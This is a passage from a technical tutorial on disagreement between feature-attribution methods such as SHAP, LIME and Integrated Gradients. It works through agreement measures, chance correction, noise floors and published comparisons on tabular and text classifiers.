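The explainer takes under 50 milliseconds per text, 40 to 60 times less than KernelSHAP with 200 masks. On Yelp, about 5,000 labeled reviews were enough for good results, but labeling them at three minutes each takes more than ten days on one processor. The explainer would therefore save time over KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks only after explaining about 27,000 reviews.

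A trained explainer always returns the same scores for the same text, but retraining it with a different random seed can change those scores. When Yang and colleagues trained one five times on the same data with different seeds, the correlation between two explainers' rankings averaged only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. Because the randomness is in the training rather than in each explanation, a user who has only one explainer can't see it.

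A useful compromise is to start from the explainer's scores and refine them with a few random orderings. On Yelp, this gave a correlation of 0.64 with two orderings, compared with 0.52 for two orderings without the explainer. The refinement can improve the scores of words that rarely appeared in the explainer's training data.

### Learning from noisy scores

Accurate labels may not be necessary. In the three-feature example, a single random ordering credits x1 with either 0 or 3, depending on whether x2 comes first. Neither is close to the Shapley value of 1.5. But a network that minimises squared error learns the average of its labels, and over many similar inputs that average is 1.5. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, state the general result. If the labels are right on average,

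error against noisy labels = error against exact labels + noise

The noise doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the left side also minimises the error that matters. Noise slows training without changing what the network learns, but bias does change it. For example, if x1 always came last in the ordering, every label would be 3, and the network would learn to output 3.

Covert and colleagues trained an image explainer on KernelSHAP scores computed from as few as 512 masks. The explainer's scores were considerably more accurate than the scores it was trained on, and about as accurate as FastSHAP's. With equal total computation, it also had a lower error than running KernelSHAP on each image, even for a set of only 250 images. As predicted, it did poorly when trained on scores from a biased estimator. LIME's coefficients were harder to learn than Shapley values because their scale varies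 from one input to the next, though the explainer's estimates were still more accurate than those it was trained on.

It is unclear how well the approach carries over to text, because these attribution tests used only images and FastSHAP did poorly on text. Yang and colleagues blame that result on memory limits, which allowed only 32 masks per text. In theory, more training could make up for the noise from using so few masks, but Covert and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy labels can make training fail and that it is hard to predict how much computation a given accuracy will need.

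### What the explainer inherits

A trained explainer inherits the assumptions of the attribution method it learns to predict. FastSHAP's default value function approximates the conditional one, using a second network trained to predict the classifier's output from only some of the features. FastSHAP can therefore give credit to a column that the classifier doesn't use. It can use marginal values instead, but the user must choose them before training. Yang and colleagues' explainer was trained on scores computed by replacing each missing word with a padding token, so its own scores depend on how the classifier responds to padding.

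The explainer also adds approximation error. In the three-feature example, x3 leads x1 by only 0.3, so errors of 0.2 in opposite directions would reverse their order. Such errors are likely to be largest on unusual inputs, and an average can hide them, as it did for the self-employed applicants. One can measure the explainer's error by comparing its output with slow, accurate computations of the target attribution for a few hundred inputs, including enough from each group that matters. This check can't show whether the target was a good choice. Explainers that perfectly reproduced Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would both pass, even though the first would rank x3 highest and the second would rank x1 highest.

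## Measuring agreement between two attributions

In the three-feature example, Shapley values give (1.5, 1.5, 1.8) and Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1, 1.8). The two scores for each feature differ by at most 0.5, but the methods rank different features first. Whether this counts as agreement depends on whether the measure compares the scores or their order.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

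In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists from three US technology and financial companies about disagreement between attribution methods. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed.

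Of the 25 participants, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. They typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen considered two explanations to disagree if they gave the same feature different signs. One participant had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. Eighteen cared about the order of the top features, and 16 also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

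Hardly anyone compared the raw values. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

Krishna and colleagues recruited these people through mailing lists and groups for explainable machine learning, so the 84% probably overstates how often data scientists in general notice disagreement. In their later online study, 14 of 19 practitioners reported disagreement, but about half of that study's participants had also taken part in the interviews.

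### The measures

Krishna and colleagues derived six measures from these answers. Four compare the top k features of each attribution, ranked by absolute size. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of the features in any set the user chooses, often all of them. Kendall's and Pearson's correlations are common alternatives.

The table compares the gradient, (6, 1, 2), with gradient times input, (6, 3, 1.8), on all eight measures, using k = 2 where a measure needs it. The gradient ranks the features x1, x3, x2, and gradient times input ranks them x1, x2, x3. The last column gives the average score for two random rankings of n features, with random signs where a measure uses signs.

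| Measure | What it computes | Example | Random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k found in both lists | 0.5 | k/n |
| Rank agreement | Share found in both lists at the same rank | 0.5 | 1/n |
| Sign agreement | Share found in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 | k/2n |
| Signed rank agreement | Share found in both with the same rank and sign | 0.5 | 1/2n |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Correlation of the ranks | 0.5 | 0 |
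| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in opposite order, over all pairs | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pearson's correlation | Correlation of the scores themselves | 0.89 | 0 |

If ri and si are the two ranks of feature i, Spearman's correlation without ties is

1 − 6·Σ(ri − si)² / [n·(n² − 1)]

Here the rank differences are 0, 1 and −1, so the result is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Of the three pairs of features, only x2 and x3 change order, so pairwise rank agreement is 2/3 and Kendall's correlation is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Without ties, Kendall's correlation is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1. The two measures therefore give the same information, although agreement can look stronger when reported as 0.67 than as 0.33.

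Pearson's correlation uses the scores a and b instead of the ranks:

Σ(ai − ā)(bi − b̄) / √[ Σ(ai − ā)² · Σ(bi − b̄)² ]

where ā and b̄ are the averages. It comes out high here because both methods give x1 by far the largest score. One dominant feature can hide a lot. The attributions (10, 1, −1) and (10, −1, 1) have opposite signs on two of their three features and still reach 0.94.

The choice of k changes both scores, even in this three-feature example. At k = 1, feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1, and at k = 2 both are 0.5. At k = 3, feature agreement returns to 1 because both lists contain every feature, while rank agreement falls to 1/3.

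Rank agreement is strict, since a feature that moves by one place counts the same as one that drops out. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version, weighted rank agreement, which gives each shared feature a credit of 1 − (change in rank)/k. At k = 3 this raises the score from 0.33 to 0.78. Another measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either, which gives 1/3 at k = 2. Its denominator is larger than feature agreement's whenever the lists differ, so the same overlap gets a lower score.

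### What chance alone produces

On average, a random ranking of n features shares a fraction k/n of its top k with any other ranking. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, where this average is 5/7, or 0.71. Two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement there can't fall below 0.6. For news texts they used k = 11, about a quarter of the average length, so random rankings of a 44-word text would average 0.25.

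Rank agreement has a much lower chance level, 1/7 in the first case and 1/44 in the second, regardless of k. Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial when either measure is below 0.75, but this threshold is much stricter for rank agreement. When the top five of seven features are compared, 0.75 is barely above chance for feature agreement but far above it for rank agreement.

The usual correction is

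(score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It turns the feature agreement of 0.75 into 0.13 and the rank agreement of 0.75 into 0.71. In the three-feature example, the chance levels at k = 2 are 2/3 and 1/3. The feature agreement of 0.5 is below chance, and is in fact the lowest value possible, since two pairs drawn from three features always share one. The rank agreement of 0.5 is above chance.

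Correcting agreement scores for chance is an old idea. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, applied such a correction to the overlap between feature sets from repeated runs of a selection procedure. Bommert, in *Package {stabm}*, the manual for a software package that computes such indices, advises against omitting the correction, but work on attribution often still omits it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, complain that people sometimes treat 0.5 as a natural midpoint for agreement scores. For the top 20 of 512 positions in a DNA sequence, they put the chance level of the Jaccard index at 0.02, so a value of 0.2 would be ten times chance.

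Correlations between random rankings average zero, but individual correlations vary around that average. Spearman's correlation between random rankings has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven features and 0.15 for 44. A correlation of 0.5 on one prediction could therefore plausibly arise by chance in a seven-column table, but is very unlikely to in a 44-word text. With three features, half of all random orderings reach 0.5 or more. Averaging over many predictions reduces this variation.

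### Near-zero scores, ties and length

In long texts, rank correlation can be low even when two methods agree on the words that matter. Most words in a 44-word news item hardly affect the classifier, so their attribution scores are close to zero and tiny differences determine their order. Suppose two methods rank the four words that matter identically at the top but put the other 40 in unrelated orders. Spearman's correlation then averages only 0.25. With seven features, of which three matter, it averages 0.82. A lower rank correlation on text than on tables may therefore reflect only that the texts have more unimportant features. Pearson's correlation would be close to 1 in both cases if the methods gave the top features similar scores, so some researchers prefer it.

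Ties also make feature agreement ambiguous. The Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 1.8) rank x3 first and tie x1 with x2, so their top two could be x3 and x1 or x3 and x2. The gradient's top two are x1 and x3, so feature agreement is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Ties are common because some explainers return exact zeros. LIME does so for every word outside the K it selects, and Patel warns that KernelSHAP's default settings can too. If the software breaks ties by column order, the zeros can make two attributions appear to agree. For example, if one method gives a nonzero score only to the first of seven columns and another only to the second, then at k = 5 the software fills both lists with the first five columns. Feature agreement is a perfect 1, although no column has a nonzero score in both attributions. It is safer to give tied features their average rank or to leave zeros out of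 the top k.

### Choosing k for each text

A fixed k suits some texts better than others. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that too small a k leaves out important words, while too large a k includes unimportant ones and inflates agreement. The inflation is worst in short texts. With k = 5, two random rankings share on average half of their top words in a ten-word sentence and an eighth in a 40-word one.

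Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, let each method's scores determine k for each text. They select the words that form peaks, meaning that a word's score is higher than those of both its neighbours and also higher than the average for the text. Consider these invented scores:

| The | film | was | truly | superb | but | too | long | overall |
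|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The average score is 0.15. "Film" scores higher than its neighbours but below average, and "truly" scores above average but lower than its neighbour "superb". That leaves "superb" and "long", so k is 2. A fixed k of 3 would add "truly", which arguably belongs to the same signal as "superb".

Kamp and colleagues measured agreement between methods on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each word that at least one method selects, they calculated the share of methods that select it, and then averaged these shares. With two methods, the score is 0.5 when they select no words in common, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

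The peaks raised average agreement by 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients compared with a fixed k of 1. Compared with a k of 4, the average number of words that human annotators highlighted, the gains were 0.02 and 0.01. There was no gain over a fixed k above 5. Part of the improvement may come from selecting more words, since Integrated Gradients averaged 7.3 peaks per text, and agreement for the methods that agreed least rose with k. The method's main advantage is that it finds a sensible k without human annotations. However, the lists it produces can differ in length, which prevents them from matching fully. PartitionSHAP, for example, averaged only 4.5 peaks.

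### An explainer compared with itself

The agreement expected by chance is the lower reference point. The upper reference point is often below 1, because an explainer that uses random sampling gives somewhat different attributions each time it runs. Its noise floor is how much its attribution for one prediction changes when only the random seed changes. A difference between two methods means little if it is no larger than this noise floor.

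Two runs of the same method can often disagree about which feature matters most. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times per prediction, each time with a different sample of 100 background records. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with ten columns, two runs put different features first in 43% of comparisons. With so few columns, KernelSHAP could run every possible mask, so the disagreement probably came from the choice of background records. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs.

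Hwang and colleagues also show how much the measured agreement depends on the choice of measure. They compared the reruns with random variations on a shared ranking, because uniformly random rankings are an easy standard to beat. On the same network and credit data, the top three features differed more than this reference in 49% of comparisons. The straight-line distance between the two lists of scores almost never exceeded its own reference, which came from dividing a fixed total at random. The two references rest on different assumptions, so the percentages aren't closely comparable, but the pattern makes sense because small changes are enough to reorder features with similar scores.

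Patel used the noise floor to judge how much binning ages changed age's attribution score. The full experiment, partly described earlier, covered 120 people and six versions of the binning, with 3, 5 or 10 bins that had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. KernelSHAP used 1,500 masks and three seeds, and LIME used 5,000 altered copies and five seeds. Patel turned off LIME's own binning of numerical columns because it would have blurred the comparison. The table shows the median change in age's score divided by the explainer's noise floor.

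| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. Without the floor, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of the binning. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, which cancelled most of the sampling noise, whereas the floor compares different seeds. A ratio far below 1, such as 0.06, therefore means that a comparison of two ordinary runs would not reveal an effect of binning on LIME, though binning may still have had one.

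These results do not establish that LIME is more robust than KernelSHAP. After Patel expressed each score as a share of the attribution's total absolute size, LIME's floor was still about five times KernelSHAP's, so LIME could hide a larger effect. Shapley values must also add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so some feature scores have to change when binning changes the prediction. LIME's surrogate can account for the same change in its constant term without changing the feature scores. Patel could not separate these explanations.

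Binning hardly changed the rankings in this experiment. For both explainers, the median Spearman correlation between attributions before and after binning was at least 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. This is the reverse of the credit example, where the scores looked stable but the order did not. A study that compares only scores or only rankings could miss a change in the other.

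Patel compared each explainer with itself, so these results don't say how far SHAP and LIME agree with each other. They do help with reading such a gap. Between two runs on unchanged data, the median Spearman correlation was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. If two methods have the same underlying scores and differ only through independent noise, the correlation between them should be roughly the square root of the product of their self-correlations:

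√(0.997 × 0.944) ≈ 0.97

A correlation of 0.6 between the two methods would be well below that, so sampling noise could not explain it. The conclusion would differ for the film and restaurant-style reviews that people often use as test data. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 200 masks had a self-correlation of 0.16 (see the previous section), so even a perfectly stable method with the same underlying scores would correlate with it at only about √0.16 = 0.4.

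The noise floor doesn't include disagreement caused by an explainer's settings, such as LIME's kernel width, or by its definition of importance. Gradient and gradient times input don't use sampling, so their noise floor is zero. The swap of x2 and x3 in the example therefore comes entirely from how the two methods define importance.

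## How far the methods agree on tables and on text

In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They started with two tables. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, including age, number of prior crimes and length of jail stay. The classifier predicts whether a commercial algorithm rated the defendant a low or high risk of reoffending. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and the classifier predicts whether each is a low or high risk of default.

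On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. Gradient methods don't work on trees, so for the two tree models they could compare only LIME with KernelSHAP. For the logistic regression and the neural network, they could compare all 15 pairs of methods. For every method with an adjustable number of samples, they increased that number until the attributions stopped changing much, and settled on 2,000. Sampling noise should therefore explain little of the disagreement on these tables.

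### Which pairs agree on tables

The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, by every measure and at every k. Methods from different pairs, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, consistently agreed less. For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant. This is only weak evidence of disagreement, because the test set held about a thousand defendants, and with only seven features a few negative correlations will turn up even between methods that agree fairly well on average.

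For the logistic regression, the agreement within both pairs follows from the formula. The model passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, so the slope for feature i is its weight bi times the steepness of the curve, which is the same for every feature. The gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank features by the size of bi, which gives every defendant the same ranking. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero rank features by the size of bi·xi. The two rankings differ when a feature has a small weight and a large value, like the first investment in the earlier example.

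In a neural network these are only tendencies. On the three-feature function, Integrated Gradients ranks the features x1, x3, x2, as do the gradient and SmoothGrad, while gradient times input puts x2 ahead of x3. Sarpong and Commey point out that most reported disagreement is between methods that compute different quantities, such as the gradient and KernelSHAP, "so it would be strange if they agreed".

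Krishna and colleagues also tried L2X on COMPAS and found that it agreed poorly with the other methods. Part of that result is hard to interpret because L2X's scores have no meaningful sign to compare with another method's.

### The effects of k, feature count and model

On COMPAS, rank agreement fell as k grew, and so did signed rank agreement. The softer weighted version was higher than plain rank agreement.

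German Credit showed lower rank agreement than COMPAS at the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of features, on both the logistic regression and the network. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a match is less likely with more features because there are more possible orderings. But chance alone would produce a drop, since two random rankings put on average 14% of features in the same place with COMPAS's seven features and 5% with German Credit's 20.

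A better test uses rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. Krishna and colleagues added a forest-cover table with 54 features and a gas-sensor table with 128, and trained a neural network on each. They saw no drastic change in agreement as the number of features rose from 7 to 128, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest table. Both estimate their scores from altered copies of the input, which is harder with more features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which compares attributions across different classifiers, also found that agreement fell only weakly as the number of features grew (correlation −0.25).

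The evidence that disagreement grows with model complexity is weaker. On both tables, disagreement for the network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for the logistic regression, and Krishna and colleagues think that complex models may be harder to explain consistently. But this comparison covers only two models, and some of the agreement on the logistic regression follows from its formula. LIME and KernelSHAP disagreed about as much on the random forest as on the boosted trees. The German Credit network was also a poor classifier. It got 64% of test cases right, and approving everyone would have done better, since 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks. A well-trained credit model may therefore show different levels of disagreement.

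### A larger credit model, and weather data

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined a much stronger credit model. They combined four sets of boosted trees with a neural network and trained the model on most of a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Given one applicant who defaulted and one who repaid, it assigns the defaulter the higher risk 95% of the time. They ranked its 17 input columns by SHAP scores for 100 test applicants and by LIME scores for 50. These global rankings don't show how often the two methods agree about one applicant.

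| Comparison of SHAP and LIME | Result | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared by the two top tens | 8 | 5.9 |
| Features shared by the two top threes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's correlation on the eight shared features | 0.43 | 0 |

An overlap of eight out of ten is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because two top tens drawn from 17 columns must share at least three features, and about one random pair in twenty shares eight or more. The Kendall correlation means that SHAP and LIME put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order. With only eight shared features, this much agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

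The rankings differed most among the top features. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP, while SHAP's top feature, the size of the loan relative to income, ranked third under LIME. Some of the difference may come from the applicants, because the two samples were different sizes. Still, switching the explanation method changed the ranking more here than switching the model did. When Pratama and Tseng used SHAP to explain the five component models separately, the rankings shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten features and had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78.

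Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, compared explanations of random forests for German Credit and for a dataset of weather events. Their interface displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side. It colours each range of a feature's values by the average attribution there, and a square shows how many of the forest's decision rules use that range. On both datasets the rules and the attributions conflicted in places. A conflict doesn't always mean that either is wrong, because the number of rules that use a range doesn't show how many records those rules apply to. They found the problem in weather data as well, but they judged agreement by eye and didn't measure how large the disagreement was.

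### News items

For text, Krishna and colleagues used AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles on four topics. Their classifier, which got 91% of test items right, was an LSTM, a network that reads words in order and updates a running summary. They explained 7,600 items with the same six methods and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest.

Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which overstates the disagreement. If one method puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every other word moves down one place. Rank agreement is then zero, although the two top-11 lists share ten words.

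The methods appear to disagree less when measured by feature agreement. This was 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input, one of the closer pairs, or 0.48 after correcting for chance.

LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.11. Noise may partly explain KernelSHAP's low average. Krishna and colleagues used 500 altered copies per item and found that using more didn't change the attributions significantly. But on Yang and colleagues' longer Yelp reviews, KernelSHAP was still noisy with 2,000 masks.

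LIME and KernelSHAP can agree very well under other conditions. Their rank correlation was 0.90 when Krishna and colleagues explained an image classifier using large segments of each picture as the features.

The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. But the text and table tests also differed in other ways, including the type of network, the number of features and the share of features with scores near zero. The comparison therefore doesn't show that language itself makes the methods disagree.

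### Recurrent networks and transformers

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared methods on two kinds of text classifier. One was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and combines the results with a single attention step. The other was DistilBERT, a small transformer. They trained three copies of each on five datasets and explained 500 test inputs per copy. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in Quora is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

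The table gives the average Kendall correlation over all the tokens of a text. For DistilBERT, the attention scores come from attention rollout.

| Methods | Classifier | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | BiLSTM | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | BiLSTM | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
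| LIME and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | BiLSTM | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | BiLSTM | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | DistilBERT | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

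When attention and pairs of closely related methods are excluded, the correlations averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On average, two methods put 71% of word pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM and 55% for DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. Methods agreed much better on single reviews than on pairs of sentences for the BiLSTM, but the task made no clear difference for DistilBERT.

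Neely and colleagues also included Grad-SHAP, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages slopes at randomly chosen points. The two methods estimate nearly the same quantity, yet their correlation on DistilBERT was only 0.39 to 0.55. This suggests that approximation error accounts for a good part of the low agreement on the transformer. Deep-SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, also approximates Shapley values. Its correlation with Grad-SHAP on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18, so two SHAP methods can rank words almost independently.

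The methods seem to disagree about more than the nearly arbitrary order of unimportant words. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), which discusses the same correlations at greater length, gives an SST-2 example where that order may have lowered the correlation. Nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", and the explanations looked alike at first glance, but the average Kendall correlation was 0.01. However, Neely and colleagues got similar results with Pearson's correlation, which should have been much higher if the methods had differed only about unimportant words.

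### Different words in the same phrase

Two methods can select different words and still point to the same part of a sentence. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* examines this with six methods and a DistilBERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. In an example about shipyard workers, 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one method's top four, but most methods' top four included at least one token from each of the phrases "are standing" and "are unloading".

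To measure the effect, the researchers divided sentences into short phrases, such as a noun with its article. They counted a phrase as selected if a method selected any word in the phrase. They chose the words by the peaks described in the previous section and used the same agreement score, which is 0.5 when two methods have nothing in common. Average agreement was 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases.

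Phrases are easier to match by chance because a sentence has only about 15 of them, compared with 24 tokens. The researchers first estimated the chance level by assuming that each method selects four words, which gave 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases. By this estimate, agreement exceeded chance by more for phrases than for words. But the peaks usually include more than four words, which makes a chance match more likely.

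They also ran a fairer comparison by shuffling each method's own scores before selecting the peaks. Averaged over the six methods, the chance level was then 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, and actual agreement was only about 0.03 higher in both cases. Methods do often choose different words from the same phrase, but on this evidence not much more often than chance would predict.

The averages hide large differences between pairs of methods. LIME and PartitionSHAP had an agreement of 0.78 for words, far above their chance levels of 0.57 and 0.56. Gradient times input and a version of Integrated Gradients that omits the final multiplication by the input barely exceeded their chance levels with any other method. When the researchers changed the threshold for peaks to ignore negative scores, every method exceeded its chance level, so this result depends on how one selects the important words.

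### Newer language models

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Llama-3.1 and Claude-4.6 to decide whether two records describe the same thing. Each model then scored how important each feature was and gave a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that should reverse the decision. The counterfactuals from ChatGPT-5, and especially from Llama-3.1, often changed features that the model had scored as unimportant. Claude-4.6's counterfactuals were more consistent with its scores.

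The models write these scores as part of their answers, whereas LIME or Integrated Gradients would calculate them from the model's behaviour. A mismatch isn't always an error. If either of two matching fields is enough for a decision, a counterfactual has to change both, whatever score the model gives each.

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) used clinical tables to compare a language model's own ranking of features with the SHAP ranking for a separate boosted-tree model. Kendall's correlation between the rankings was −0.40 when the prompt contained a few examples and 0.62 when it also contained SHAP information, but the rankings may correctly differ because they describe two different classifiers.

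### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used low agreement between methods to argue that attention doesn't explain a BiLSTM's predictions. They compared the model's attention weights with gradient times input and with single-word occlusion, and found weak Kendall correlations. According to Neely and colleagues, this argument assumes that a faithful ranking must correlate with the rankings from established methods.

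Other researchers adopted this standard. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, modified a BiLSTM and cited the higher correlation between its attention weights and Integrated Gradients as evidence that the weights had become more faithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged Jain and Wallace's approach later in 2019, in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Neely and colleagues used one of their checks, which disables attention by giving every word the same weight. If accuracy stays the same, the classifier doesn't need attention for the task. On all five datasets, the BiLSTM's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. DistilBERT's fell from 78% to 60% on MNLI and from 87% to 77% on SNLI. A BiLSTM is therefore a poor model for testing whether attention can explain predictions in general.

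Neely and colleagues' main objection is that nobody has shown any of the established methods to be correct. Their own results illustrate the problem with judging attention by its agreement with those methods, as Jain and Wallace did. On DistilBERT, attention had an average correlation of 0.17 with the other methods, while those methods had an average correlation of only 0.11 with each other. By Jain and Wallace's standard, attention would do at least as well as LIME or Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT. It would do much worse on the BiLSTM, where the corresponding averages were 0.18 and 0.43.

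The two methods that Jain and Wallace used as a standard also have known faults. Both can give zero to two features when either feature alone is enough to keep the score at its maximum, as in the example of the network with a maximum of 1. If those features were the words "superb" and "brilliant" in a review, an attention mechanism that put most of its weight on them would disagree with both methods but be more accurate.

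Neely and colleagues also doubt that each prediction has one ideal ranking. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is hard to see why one would be more important than the other. The three-feature function supports this doubt, since several rankings of its features are correct answers to different questions.

Agreement between methods can be evidence that they are faithful, provided the methods can fail independently. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* compares agreement to replication in science, where a finding is more credible if different approaches confirm it. By this reasoning, a method that disagrees with most of the others is more likely to be the unfaithful one. But many methods can't fail independently. LIME and PartitionSHAP, the pair that agreed best, both work by removing words, so they could share any error that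 comes from running the classifier on unnatural text.

Rejecting the correlation test doesn't show that attention weights are good attributions, because they have other weaknesses unrelated to agreement, such as the lack of a sign.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Neely and colleagues (2022) recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Krishna and colleagues studied how people make such a choice in an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for defendants whom the COMPAS network had rated high risk.

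In 68% of their responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues selected the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree. They describe the selection inconsistently, as examples with high disagreement in the main text and as those with the highest rank correlation in an appendix. The participants' judgments matched the measurements for particular pairs of methods. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad thought the two agreed to some extent, and everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed.

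When participants saw a disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. Industry participants chose KernelSHAP more often (80%) than academics did (60%).

Krishna and colleagues grouped the reasons into three main themes:

- In 33% of cases, participants thought one method was better in general, because of its theory, its stability or its more recent publication.
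- In 32%, one explanation fitted their intuition better.
- In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tables.

Someone using the first or third reason would make the same choice whatever the two explanations showed. Judging by intuition does depend on what they show, but it tests whether the classifier behaves sensibly, which is often in doubt. Someone relying on intuition would have preferred an explanation that hid the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". One participant responded more usefully to a surprising result, seeing the large scores for age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

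Perhaps the best answer came from a participant who chose "it depends" and wanted to know whether the aim was to compare the defendant with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to the input. Integrated Gradients does the first and the gradient does the second, so clarifying the aim can resolve the conflict.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolve disagreements in their own work. The answers come from only the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement at work, 86% of whom used ad hoc rules or didn't know what to do. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity.

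Twelve out of 14 is 86%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 96%, which is still a majority at the lower end. Data scientists who don't specialise in explanation methods may well be even less prepared to settle such conflicts.

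## Why the methods disagree

The function f = x1²·x2 + 2·x3 involves no sampling noise, so any difference between its attributions comes from how the methods define importance. The table lists each method's scores at (1, 3, 0.9), where f is 4.8. All the methods except the gradient compare the input with a baseline of zero.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Inputs that the method uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
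| Gradient | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | The input and its immediate surroundings |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 10.8 | The input and its immediate surroundings |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 7.8 | The input with all features or all but one |
| LIME, width 1 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.8 | 5.53 | All eight masks, with more weight on fuller ones |
| LIME, width 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.8 | 5.13 | All eight masks, weighted more evenly |
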